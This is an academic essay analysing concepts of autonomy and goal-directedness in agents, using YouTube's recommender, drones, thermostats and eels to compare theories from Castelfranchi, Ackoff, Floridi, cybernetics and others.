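Some of the disagreement comes from using "autonomy" for both freedom over means and freedom over goals. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished *executive autonomy*, the ability to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, from *motivational autonomy*, or goal autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. His lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) describe goal autonomy as the complete form. By these definitions,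 YouTube's recommender has executive autonomy but not goal autonomy.

Castelfranchi also treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous *from* someone or something, with regard to a particular goal or action, in a particular context. A surgeon, for example, may be autonomous from the hospital's managers in deciding where to cut but depend on them for an operating theatre. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) point out that working within an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by providing powers and resources, such as the hospital facilities without which the surgeon could hardly operate.

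YouTube's recommendation software is autonomous from the company's staff in choosing which video comes next, but not from the company in what counts as success. It also depends on viewers for its records. These descriptions are compatible because autonomy is relative to a particular party and a particular matter. Asking "autonomous from whom?" also distinguishes control by a participant from control by a designer.

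Castelfranchi classes the goals that evolution produced and the goals that engineers designed together as inborn or given. He includes goals that someone has written into an agent from outside, which he says involve no real choice. He contrasts these with goals that an agent *adopts*. An agent adopts a goal when it believes that someone else has that goal and comes to have it for that reason. The adopter needs some motive, which may be selfish, as in Adam Smith's example of the baker who provides our dinner out of regard for his own interest.

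An employee and a recommender both work towards someone else's goal, but only the employee adopts it. The employee does so in return for wages, and can refuse or resign. The recommender has no such motive, because engineers built in the objective of increasing viewing time. An adopted goal also lapses when the other person gives it up. An estate agent stops looking for buyers when the owner decides not to sell, but a recommender would go on increasing viewing time until somebody changed the software, even if nobody at the company still wanted that. In that respect, the recommender depends less on its owner's wishes than an employee does.

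Autonomous agents also have some protection, which Castelfranchi called a "double filter", against others' attempts to change their goals. The agent thinks about what others tell it before believing it, and others can change its goals only by changing its beliefs. Promises and threats do not directly change beliefs, so a bribe may persuade someone to say that it is raining but not to believe it.

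Huber, in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, turned a similar idea into a measurement. BDI agents explicitly represent their beliefs, desires and intentions. Huber counts the layers of reasoning and representation on the shortest route from outside influences to an agent's goals, and does the same for its beliefs, intentions and plans. A score of zero means outsiders have direct access and complete control, while an infinite score means nothing outside can have any influence.

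A rough version of Huber's count is useful for recommenders, even though they are not BDI programs. A viewer's click passes through the log and the model before it affects a suggestion, and it never reaches the training objective. An engineer can edit the objective directly. Because Huber counts layers along the shortest route, the recommender would score zero for goals, however many layers separate the objective from viewers.

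### Agents that generate their own goals

In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe take the stricter view that an autonomous agent must generate its own goals. It generates them from *motivations*, which are lasting preferences that do not derive from any further goal. Greed, for example, is a motivation because it does not specify anything to achieve, but it may lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

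Luck and colleagues define four classes of thing, each contained in the one before. An *entity* is anything. An *object* is an entity that can do something, such as a knife, which can cut. An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, which may belong to whoever is using it, so the knife becomes an agent when someone cuts a steak with it. An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one motivation. An agent without motivations is a *server agent*, such as a robot that rivets panels onto an aeroplane. The robot would be autonomous if it had motivations such as hunger and achievement.

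They defend this definition by arguing that goals have to start somewhere. If the knife serves the diner's goal, and the diner is eating to please a host, the host's goal must come from somewhere too. To avoid an endless chain, at least one agent must generate its own goals. By this reasoning, YouTube's recommender is a server agent, and its goals start with people at the company.

Luck and colleagues think an agent can be autonomous without being independent of others. It can take on someone else's goal, but only if doing so serves its own motivations. If Michael asks Steve to help him write a paper, Steve may refuse because he has motivations of his own. A cup has none, so anyone can use it as a paperweight without its agreement.

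However, the distinction between goals and motivations is less firm than it looks. Luck and colleagues represent each motivation by its kind, its strength and whether that strength is fixed. An engineer could describe "as much viewing time as possible" as a motivation of fixed strength. Like greed, it can never be fully satisfied, and it gives rise to more specific goals, such as finding a video that will keep Ana watching. The formal definition allows this description, which would make the recommender an autonomous agent.

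Luck and colleagues could reply that viewing time does derive from a further goal, because it matters to the company only as a source of profit. But that goal is the company's, and nothing in the software corresponds to it. Luck and colleagues also allow designers to guide agents' behaviour by giving them suitable motivations. Huber objected to an earlier version of their definition because an agent would count as autonomous even if an outside force completely dominated its motivations. He found this "completely antithetical to the idea of autonomy". The ability to refuse distinguishes Steve from the recommender better than having motivations does.

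Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, agree with Cristianini and colleagues on where goals come from. They assume that both people and machines follow deterministic laws, so every goal a system has depends on its original structure and what has happened to it since. New goals can arise only from outside input or as steps towards existing goals. If autonomy required goals that were new in some stronger sense, nothing would be autonomous. A person choosing between watching television and going to the cinema decides autonomously even if both goals existed beforehand.

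But they require an autonomous system to have several top-level goals, meaning goals that are not just steps towards other goals, and to choose which to pursue. A chess computer chooses its moves but is not autonomous, in their view, because it "has a one-track mind". Some of the system's top-level goals should also be ones it never completes. A maid who must make sure there are always clean dishes has a goal of this kind, unlike a child asked to wash the dishes, who is done when the sink is empty.

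Covrigaru and Lindsay add that an autonomous system should need no more programming once it starts to run. It can learn, and others can teach it, but nobody changes its program directly. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and a recommender would rank low by their standards. YouTube's recommender combines measures such as clicks and satisfaction, but it does not choose which of them to prioritize on a given day, and engineers do change its program directly.

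### Ackoff's classes of system

In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971), the management scholar Russell Ackoff ranks systems by whether they can choose their behaviour, their goals or both. His ranking covers machines and organisations as well as people.

| Class | Behaviour | Outcome | Ackoff's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Varies, but each event determines it | Fixed | Thermostat, compass |
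| Goal-seeking | Varies, and the system chooses it | Fixed | Electronic rat that solves mazes, automatic pilot |
| Purposive | Varies, and the system chooses it | Varies, but circumstances or instructions determine it | Computer that plays noughts and crosses or draughts |
| Purposeful | Varies, and the system chooses it | Varies, and the system chooses it | Human being |

A thermostat cannot choose, in Ackoff's sense, because it can react to each event in only one way. The electronic rat can try different responses to the same situation. It turns right when it hits a wall, goes the opposite way if that fails, and goes back if that fails too. With a memory, it can take the successful route next time. A recommender is goal-seeking in the same way, since it can offer Ana something else if she ignores the knife video, and it stores the result.

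The game-playing computer has several goals, but someone else chooses which game it plays. It is purposive because winning is common to all its goals. Only purposeful systems can change their goals while conditions stay the same, and Ackoff says that they display will by doing so. In *On Purposeful Systems*, Ackoff and Emery (1972) derived a similar sequence of concepts, from function to choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness, and applied it to human and social behaviour.

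An employee is hard to place in this scheme. According to SEBoK's *Purposive (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, people who perform set tasks on demand are purposive, as are most machines and software. But the same person can be purposeful when deciding whether to take the job.

Ackoff calls a change "autonomous" if no change in the environment was either necessary or sufficient for it. This is almost the opposite of how Cristianini and colleagues use the word. Ackoff would say that the door with a motion sensor only reacts, although it meets their definition, and that the door that opens at random, which doesn't meet it, acts autonomously.

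Ackoff's definition of purposefulness is also easy to meet. He describes a system with two devices and a controller that turns on one or the other at random. In one environment, device A pursues one goal and device B another, and in a second environment they swap goals. The system can pursue either goal in either environment, so Ackoff counts it as purposeful.

If YouTube's recommender tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to increase viewing time or advertising revenue that day, it would be purposeful by Ackoff's definition. But the company would have as much power over the recommender as before, because the company wrote both options and could replace them at any time. Covrigaru and Lindsay recognized this problem and denied that generating goals at random is enough for autonomy. SEBoK's *Purposeful (glossary)* (2025) counts "sufficiently complex machines" as purposeful, but replacing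 the coin toss with a more complex process would not reduce the company's power over the recommender.

### Goals that keep a living thing alive

Other critics think that a goal belongs to a system only if the system's existence depends on it. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued along these lines in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) when he criticised cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. The founders of cybernetics had called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful, but Jonas replied that it only serves the purpose of the people who fired it. A machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism must keep taking in and using food to exist, so it has something at stake in what it does. Some writers on robotics similarly argue that an agent's goals are its own because it has to keep its body stable.

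The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the best-known account of how living things maintain themselves, which they called *autopoiesis*, or self-production. *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) quotes a definition with two conditions. The system must be a network of processes whose products continually regenerate the network, and these products must also make the system a distinct unit. Unlike a thermostat, which makes none of its own parts, a living cell meets both conditions. It makes the enzymes that build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so that they can go on working.

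When Maturana and Varela introduced autopoiesis, or self-production, they thought that purposes belonged to an observer's description of a living system, not to the system itself. Varela later changed his mind. In 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued, partly on the basis of Jonas's work, that organisms have purposes of their own. The claim that self-production gives an organism its own goals therefore needs an argument beyond the definition of autopoiesis.

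Froese and colleagues distinguish *behavioural autonomy*, which concerns how a system interacts with its environment, from *constitutive autonomy*, which concerns whether it produces and maintains itself. Cristianini and colleagues' definition is behavioural. Froese and colleagues think that behavioural definitions risk making the word "autonomy" meaningless because so many things meet them. The automatic door is a good example. But definitions based on self-production mostly apply only to organisms, so they are of little use for comparing machines.

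The American eel is a difficult case for the biological view, which holds that a goal is an agent's own only when the agent's continued existence depends on it. The eel migrates to spawn once, after years in rivers or coastal waters. It stops eating on the way, and biologists believe that it dies after spawning. The migration does not keep the eel alive, so on the biological view the eel is not pursuing its own goal when it migrates.

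A defender of the biological view could say that the migration serves the eel's descendants, which depend on it. But then the eel's goal serves the survival of something else, much as a recommender's goal serves a company. The defender could instead say that a goal is an organism's own if it arises from the processes that usually keep the organism alive, even if that particular goal does not help it survive. This view is more plausible and still excludes recommenders, but it gives up the simple test of whether the system would survive without the goal.

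### Whether recommenders come close to self-production

Cristianini and colleagues remark in passing that a recommender "approaches the condition of an autopoietic process". They say it must perform well to keep its participants, whose records it needs to go on making good suggestions.

Such a loop exists, but it does not produce most of the system's parts. The viewers come from outside the system, factories make the servers, and engineers write the software and replace broken equipment. The system produces its records and an updated model, but a cell produces much more of itself, including its enzymes and membrane.

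"Approaches" is also a strange word to use about autopoiesis because, as Froese and colleagues report, Varela thought that a system either is autopoietic or is not. He described a wider class of autonomous systems, whose processes depend on one another and form a distinct unit without necessarily making physical parts. Suggestions, viewing, records and training depend on one another in roughly this way. However, none of them could continue without electricity and maintenance, which the loop helps provide only by earning money for the company.

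Mark Bickhard's account, which Froese and colleagues also discuss, fits the remark better. He thinks a system is autonomous to the extent that it actively contributes to its own persistence. A recommender that keeps its viewers gives the company a reason to keep running it, but the company still decides whether to continue and does the work, just as a restaurant does when it keeps a popular dish on its menu.

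The loop would be more complete if the company counted as part of the system, since advertising pays for the engineers and the servers. The system would then do much more to maintain itself, but its goal would no longer come from outside, because the people who set the goal would be part of the system. The remark about autopoiesis therefore cannot help show that a system with a goal set from outside is autonomous.

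### Five systems compared

To make the views easier to compare, the table applies them to the same cases and adds a drone that flies itself to a destination chosen by its operator. Ackoff did not discuss eels or recommenders, so their classes come from applying his definitions.

| System | What chooses the actions | Who or what set the goal | Who can change the goal | Ackoff's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
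| Drone | Its navigation software | Operator | Operator, even in flight | Goal-seeking |
| Employee with some freedom in the job | Employee | Employer, with the employee's agreement | Employer, but the employee can resign | Purposive at work, purposeful in general |
| Thermostat | Its switching rule | Householder | Householder | State-maintaining |
| Migrating eel | Eel | Evolution | Nobody | Goal-seeking, at least on the journey |
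| Recommender | Software, using viewers' records | Company | Company | Goal-seeking |

Cristianini and colleagues would count all five as autonomous. Ackoff would agree that most of them, though not the thermostat, choose their behaviour. Castelfranchi's distinction separates the employee from the other four, because only the employee adopts the goal for a motive and can give it up. The eel is the only one whose goal nobody can change, so it is the least representative of the five.

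If the operator flew the drone by remote control, it would be heteronomous even if its goal were the same, like the taxi driver whose passenger calls out every turn. The strongest point in favour of Cristianini and colleagues' definition is that it distinguishes this drone from one that chooses its own actions. A definition that called the drone heteronomous whenever someone else chose its destination would not.

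### What the disagreement is about

Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "autonomous". Cristianini and colleagues, Castelfranchi, and Luck and colleagues could all agree that YouTube's software picks the videos and that the company set the goal and can change it, but they might still disagree about whether to call the system autonomous. No further fact about YouTube would settle that disagreement. Luck and colleagues write that "it matters little what we call autonomy" provided that agents are as robust and flexible as people want. However, the word can mislead readers into thinking that nobody is in charge. "Executive autonomy" is clearer because it prompts readers to ask who sets the goal.

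The rest of the dispute is about whether autonomy depends on where a goal came from, on whether it is the system's own, or on whether someone else can change it.

Where a goal came from seems to matter least to an agent's autonomy. Any agent's goals can be traced back to something outside it, such as evolution, upbringing or an engineer. Huber finds it counterintuitive to ignore the source of an agent's goals, but his own measurement counts the layers that protect the goals from outside influence, so it depends on who can influence them now. Two agents with the same layers would get the same score even if a designer had given one its goals and the other had worked out its own.

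Whether a goal is the system's own matters more for some purposes. If Jonas is right, things can go well or badly for an eel but not for a torpedo. Ownership also limits which goals a system can pursue for long. An animal that stopped looking for food would soon die, while a recommender could keep pursuing an objective that drove its viewers away for as long as the company was willing to pay for it. But whose goal it is doesn't affect whether the software or an employee chose the knife video for Ana.

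The power to change a goal matters most for explaining what a recommender does over several years. The software's own processes explain why Ana saw the knife video on a particular evening, but not why YouTube's suggestions began to favour longer viewing in 2012. Even someone who knew every detail of the earlier software could not have predicted that change without knowing that the company planned to give the software a new goal.

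Cristianini and colleagues are right that a recommender can choose its actions under a goal set by a company. This does not make it independent of the company in the way an eel is independent of everyone. The company's control over the recommender's actions also depends on how often it changes the goal and how narrowly it defines it. If engineers changed the goal before every suggestion and made it so specific that only one video could satisfy it, they would in effect be choosing the videos themselves.

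## Telling a goal from an instruction

Cristianini and colleagues count a recommender as autonomous partly because the company gives it a goal and lets the software choose the videos. That reasoning requires a way to tell goals from instructions, and wording alone does not reliably distinguish them.

"Show video 7" sounds like an instruction, but it also sets a goal, that video 7 should appear on the screen, which the software can reach in only one way. Engineers have to turn a goal like "keep people watching" into a more exact instruction, such as "rank the candidates by expected viewing time", before a computer can use it. That instruction specifies a calculation but leaves open which video will rank first.

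Conditional instructions are harder still. "If the viewer liked video 3, show video 7" specifies an action, but whether the software takes it depends on the viewer. Someone could write a rule like this for every situation that might arise. Researchers call the complete set a *policy*, represented by π in the equations for an autonomous agent. Every program has a policy, even if nobody has written it out, because its code and stored data together determine what it will do in each situation, or the probability of each action.

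In the invented example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the catalogue has five videos, so Ana could have watched any of 2⁵ = 32 combinations. An engineer could work out the similarity formula's suggestion for each combination, put the results in a 32-row table and delete the formula. Ana would notice no difference as long as Ben's and Chloe's records stayed the same. One row would be "bread and sourdough: show knives", which looks just like an instruction. If Ben's and Chloe's records could vary too, the table would need 32,768 rows. For a single viewer and a catalogue of 1,000 videos, the number of rows would have 302 digits.

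### Levels of delegation

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, explain why it is hard to separate actions from goals. Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that will produce it, perhaps without knowing which. They therefore define a task as a pair, τ = (α, *g*), where α is the action and *g* is the state of the world it brings about. Delegations differ in how much of the task the "client" specifies and how much the "contractor" decides.

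In *close* delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to carry it out. In *open* delegation, the client leaves something for the contractor to decide. The contractor may have to choose the plan, if the client asks only for a result or describes the action in general terms. The contractor may also have to judge when a condition is met, as in "if it is the case, do *x*".

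Falcone and Castelfranchi point out in a footnote that a contractor given a conditional instruction still has some discretion, even if the condition is exact. The contractor must test the condition itself, and the test may be complicated enough to need its own plan. A recommender can check whether a viewer pressed "like" on video 3 by looking up one entry, but to check whether a viewer would enjoy a lesson on sharpening knives, it has to make a prediction, which is most of a recommender's work. A rule that specifies a single action can therefore still leave nearly the whole decision to the system following it.

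Applied to a recommender, the levels look like this:

| What the company specifies | What the software decides |
|---|---|
| "Show video 7 to everyone" | Nothing |
| "Show video 7 to anyone who liked video 3" | Whether the viewer liked video 3, by looking it up |
| "Show video 7 to anyone who would enjoy it" | Who would enjoy it |
| "Show everyone a cooking video" | Which cooking video |
| "Show whatever will most increase viewing time" | Which video each viewer sees |

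Clients may delegate openly to save effort or because they lack skill. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a client also often cannot specify the task fully, because success depends on local and up-to-date knowledge. For example, no employee of a video site knows what Ana finished watching a minute ago. But the more the contractor decides, the more likely the result is to differ from what the client expected.

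On this account, a contractor's autonomy also depends on who checks the work. The client can check whether the task succeeded, ask a third party to check, leave it to the contractor, or not check at all. A recommender system whose results staff studied every day would be less autonomous than one with the same objective that judged its own performance.

Castelfranchi had earlier used "executive autonomy" to mean the freedom to choose the means to a given goal. The paper calls this freedom "planning autonomy" and uses "executive autonomy" only for the execution of a plan that someone else has fully specified.

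Falcone and Castelfranchi also consider contractors who reinterpret the task. A contractor who gives "literal help" does exactly what the client asked. One who gives "critical help" achieves the result by a different plan, and one who gives "hyper-critical help" serves interests the client overlooked, even if that means sacrificing the result the client wanted. A person whose manager told her to increase viewing time might guess that the company doesn't want viewers to feel cheated afterwards. A recommender accounts for this only if engineers have put it into the objective or the rules. It can choose among the videos but cannot reinterpret the objective, so the objective works like an instruction for comparing them.

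*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar range for newer AI agents, from those doing work simple enough for a subroutine to those that can pursue any number of sub-goals without asking permission. An ordinary recommender is somewhere in between, because it selects from a huge catalogue but cannot decide to commission a new series to increase viewing time.

### Counting the remaining choices

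One way to measure how much a company leaves open to its software is to count the options that remain. Suppose the software has to fill an ordered slate of three places from ten candidate videos. There are ten possibilities for the first place, nine for the second and eight for the third, so the software can choose among 720 slates. If the company fixes the first place, 72 slates remain. If it fixes the first two, 8 remain, and if it fixes all three, 1 remains.

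In bits, these numbers are about 9.5, 6.2, 3 and 0. A bit is the amount of choice in a yes-or-no decision between equal alternatives, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of slates. By this measure, a company that fixes the first place still leaves the software about two-thirds of the choice.

The count also covers rules that do not specify a particular video. Suppose two of the ten candidates are news reports and the company requires at least one of them in every slate. That leaves 384 slates, or 8.6 bits, so the rule removes less than one bit.

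However, the count is misleading for objectives. Suppose the company asks for the slate with the highest expected viewing time, and no two slates tie. Only one slate qualifies, as if the company had fixed all three places, but the company has not specified any of the videos and may not know which they are. A fixed slate would also stay the same if the viewer changed from Ana to Chloe, whereas the best slate may be mostly cooking videos for Ana and mostly chess videos for Chloe.

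A more informative measure is how uncertain someone would be about a viewer's slate if they knew what the company had specified but not what the viewer had watched. If the objective produced each of the 720 slates equally often across all viewers, this person would still need the full 9.5 bits to identify the slate, and the viewer's record would supply them. If three videos were so popular that everyone got the same slate, an individual's record would supply no information about it, even though the company had not picked the videos.

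The result also depends on where the counting starts. Whoever picked the ten candidates from a catalogue of a million videos made a choice of about 178 bits, far more than it takes to specify the order of the final slate.

Engineers who set an objective that only one video can satisfy are therefore choosing the video only if they know which video it is, or at least set the objective in order to get that video.

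### Learning, foresight and intervention

One can also draw the line by how the system works, or by what its controller knows and does. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own experience. On this view, a thermostat has very little autonomy because its designer supplied the switching rule. A recommender has much more, because the link from bread and sourdough to knives came from viewers like Ben, who watched all three videos.

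Learning comes in degrees. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) ranks a system's ability to adapt as contextual, parametric or reflective. A recommender would probably count as contextual if it took account of Ana's latest click without changing its model, and as parametric if it updated the numbers in its model.

But an agent can learn without choosing its own actions. A warehouse worker who obeys a vibrating wristband may get faster with practice, while the software still chooses every shelf. A recommender can also go on choosing after engineers stop retraining it, using what it has already learned from viewers. It is therefore better to ask who supplied the pairings of situations with actions than whether the system is still learning. The company supplied the pairing in the rule about videos 3 and 7, but it gave the recommender only a method of working out pairings from the log.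 By this standard, a thermostat is closer to following instructions than a recommender is, although the definition of autonomy includes both.

Foreseeability is an ambiguous criterion. It counts an agent as following instructions if its controller could have foreseen its action, as an engineer who types "show video 7" can, but "could have" may mean in principle or in practice. In principle, an engineer with the code, the complete log and enough time could calculate any suggestion that did not depend on random numbers, so almost every suggestion is foreseeable. In practice, the engineer would have to run the program to find out, which means letting the software choose first.

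Even the practical version of the test gives wrong answers. Suppose a manager teaches a clerk the rules of long multiplication and hands over two twenty-digit numbers. The manager cannot foresee which digits the clerk will write down, but the rules determine every digit. Conversely, a dog's owner can be almost certain that the dog will run to its bowl at six o'clock, yet the dog still chooses to go. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat unexpected results as a likely consequence of open delegation, but that does not make such results a test for it.

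How much a controller can foresee also depends on the level of detail. In 2012, YouTube could foresee that its new objective would favour longer viewing, but not what any particular viewer would see.

The most practical criterion is whether the controller intervenes while the system is running. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), for example, takes autonomy to be "the ability to function with minimal or no human intervention after deployment". It also distinguishes people who take part in a system's decisions ("human-in-the-loop") from those who supervise it ("human-on-the-loop").

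Interventions are fairly easy to observe, but their absence shows little about who chose the actions. A shop door on a timer may run for years without anyone touching it, yet it does exactly what the manager's timetable specifies. For one form of initiative, Falcone and Castelfranchi require the agent not only to act without an immediate command but also to decide on the right moment through its own relation with the environment. Some interventions also leave the choice of actions to the system. An operator who sends a drone to a new destination leaves it to find the route. We can therefore tell whether an intervention reduces executive autonomy only if we already know whether it specified a goal or an action, which is what the criterion was supposed to settle.

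The table compares the three criteria with Cristianini and colleagues' definition. In the table, the recommender's staff do not select individual videos. This would need to be checked separately for any real service.

| System | Learns from experience | Controller cannot foresee the action | Runs without intervention | Autonomous by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door on a timer | No | No | Yes | No |
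| Thermostat | No | No, given the temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Clerk multiplying by fixed rules | No | Yes, in practice | Yes | No |
| Recommender | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |

None of the criteria matches the definition in every row. But they all give the same result for the recommender, so it does not seem to be a borderline case, at least as described here.

### How the description affects the answer

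In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argue that whether something is an agent depends on how one describes it. They propose three guidelines for agenthood: interactivity, the ability to change state in response to a stimulus; autonomy, the ability to change state without one; and adaptability, the ability to change the rules by which state changes. Under this definition of autonomy, unlike Cristianini and colleagues', a door that opened at random would be autonomous.

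All three properties depend on a *level of abstraction*. Floridi's *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* defines this as a set of observables, which are variables with specified possible values and a stated meaning. For example, a driver can describe a traffic light as red, amber or green, but the people who build it need wavelengths. Leaving out observables can make an orderly process look random. If someone watching a chess game could see only which column each piece was in, a rook moving along its column would seem to stand still, and captures would seem to happen by chance. Similarly, a recommender's suggestions can look random to someone who can't see the viewing records.

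Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, apply the idea to software that learns. To a user who sees only its interactions with the environment, the software appears interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and therefore an agent. They argue that once the user sees the code, the software turns out to be simply following rules, so it is not adaptable.

The second half of this argument is less convincing than the first. When Ana clicked on chess openings, her similarity to Ben fell, but the formula for similarity stayed the same. Whether the system's rules changed depends on whether the similarities count as part of those rules or as data to which a fixed rule applies. An engineer with full access to the code can describe the system either way, so revealing the code doesn't settle whether the system adapts.

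The argument also weakens Cristianini and colleagues' definition less than it weakens a definition that requires learning, because a system can respond to its environment while following fixed rules.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, answered Floridi and Sanders by separating the user's view of a system from its designer's view. They imagined a table that controls an artificial agent, and asked whether the agent could modify it. An agent that cannot modify its table might seem human to a user but not to its designer, and they concluded that such an agent is not a moral agent. A recommender that updates its model can modify its table at least in part, although it does not modify its objective. The reply also shows that two levels of abstraction can both be legitimate without being equally useful. The code is relevant to the question of what the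 designer decided, even if the user doesn't know it.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the claim to every part of agency. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a choice the observer makes. For example, whether a system is the source of an action depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires a change in the policy itself. An observer can even describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C as having that goal, just as one can describe "show video 7" as a goal.

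Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, a stronger claim than their examples require. They themselves mention a possible guide to the choice, which is to prefer the description that best predicts or explains what a system does.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) looks for agency in how a system itself initiates its actions, and presents this as more promising than relying on an observer's interpretation. It reports an argument that if something outside a system had to define the system's boundary, the result would be an infinite regress. In the account it describes, an agent also determines its own goals or norms. A video recommender would fail that condition if a company set its objective, no matter how many videos it could choose from.

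To show who chose Ana's next video, a description has to include what the company specified, what viewers did and what the software showed. A monthly total of viewing time is too coarse because it leaves out individual suggestions, and a description that omits the company's staff cannot show whether one of them picked the video.

It must also treat the log as either part of the system or outside it. If the log is outside, the software applies a fixed procedure to whatever comes in, much as the clerk does with the two numbers. Cristianini and colleagues have a reason to put the log inside, because they count the users, who produce it, as part of the system. The pairing of bread and sourdough with knives then comes from within the system. But if an employee typed that row into the table because the company wanted to promote the knife video, the row would be an instruction, even if the same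 program read it.

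## From choosing actions to pursuing a goal

A system can choose its own actions without aiming at anything, as a fountain does if it changes colour in response to nearby sounds. Cristianini and colleagues therefore define goal-directed agents as a narrower class than autonomous ones. A goal-directed agent's behaviour fits a model in which it picks actions for their *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent must also do better on average than random choice at achieving some outcome, which then counts as its goal.

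The model only has to fit the behaviour, so the agent need not calculate anything or find the best action. Whether the agent is goal-directed also depends on its surroundings. If someone cuts the wire between a thermostat and its boiler, the thermostat switches as before, but it controls the room's temperature no better than random switching would.

### A crowdsourcing job that labels pictures

Because this definition requires autonomy, no heteronomous agent can be goal-directed, however reliable its results. Suppose a customer on Mechanical Turk pays three workers to label each of a million photographs. The labels will be far more accurate than random words. But Cristianini and colleagues would count the system as heteronomous because the customer decides what it does, so by their definition accurate labelling cannot be its goal.

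The goal could still belong to a larger system that includes the customer, just as an excavator can count as autonomous together with its driver. We can find out which system has the goal by asking what would correct the labels if they went wrong. Some workers might start typing "photo" for every picture. If the labels stay useless until the customer notices and reposts the job, only the larger system pursues accurate labels, because the correction comes from the customer. If the platform's software detects that the three answers disagree and sends the picture to more workers, the platform itself is choosing actions that suit the outcome, so it can be goal-directed even though the customer set the goal. The labels might be equally accurate in both cases, so their accuracy alone does not show whose goal it is.

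The definition is less convincing for people. A clerk who follows every instruction exactly may do so to keep her job, which is surely a goal. As with workers on Mechanical Turk, whether she is autonomous depends on which decision we consider. She is heteronomous in how she fills in the forms, but autonomous and goal-directed in deciding to obey.

### Clocks, guns and torpedoes

The idea that a machine can have a purpose in this sense is much older than recommender systems. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed classifying animals and machines by how their outputs relate to their inputs, without considering their internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time or ..." with another object or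 event.

They admitted that this was vague but thought purpose was a real feature of voluntary acts. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract. They also denied that all machines are purposeful. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's orderly movement does not lead to any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it steers itself towards a ship.

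Cristianini and colleagues' definition gives the same results for a slightly different reason. A clock runs regardless of what happens around it, and whoever holds the gun chooses where it fires, so neither is autonomous. The torpedo is autonomous, and it hits ships more often than one that turned at random would.

Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, in which the object uses its remaining distance from the goal to correct its course. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because the snake moves too fast to correct it. Cristianini and colleagues use "purposeful" and "teleological" interchangeably, which loses this distinction.

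A recommender that maximises viewing time fits the 1943 account badly, because more viewing is always better and so there is no final condition to reach. Its training does involve negative feedback. If the model predicts eight minutes of viewing and the viewer leaves after three, training reduces the error. But that error is the gap between predicted and actual viewing time, not the system's distance from its goal. Cristianini and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing a goal to be either keeping something steady or maximising it.

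The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He argued that it covers far too much, since almost anything ends up in some definite relation to something else. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall would seem to qualify. He also argued that it leaves out real purposes. A man may grope in the dark for matches that do not exist, and his behaviour cannot be correlated with them.

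Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that science has to recognise purpose from the act, not from the kind of thing that performs it. They imagined a car chasing a man to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or automatic controls steered it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines cannot have purposes, but it does not by itself address the stone or the matches.

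Requiring negative feedback rules out the stone, which does nothing to correct its path. Expected utility helps account for the man looking for matches, because he acts on the chance that he will find some. However, he cannot meet the requirement to do better than random, since no way of searching that room will succeed. Cristianini and colleagues could answer that he does better on average across all the rooms he searches, most of which contain matches. Whether he meets the requirement then depends on which situations go into the average. Similarly, a recommender can beat random choice over a year and still fail with one viewer every day.

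### What "better than random" demands

Suppose a site has two videos and two equally common types of viewer, cooks and chess players. The table gives the probability that each type clicks on each video.

| | Cooks | Chess players | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Video B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If the site picks a video at random, always shows A, or always shows B, 35% of viewers click. If it shows A to cooks and B to chess players, the rate rises to (60% + 50%)/2 = 55%. The site can therefore do better than random choice only by responding to the viewer.

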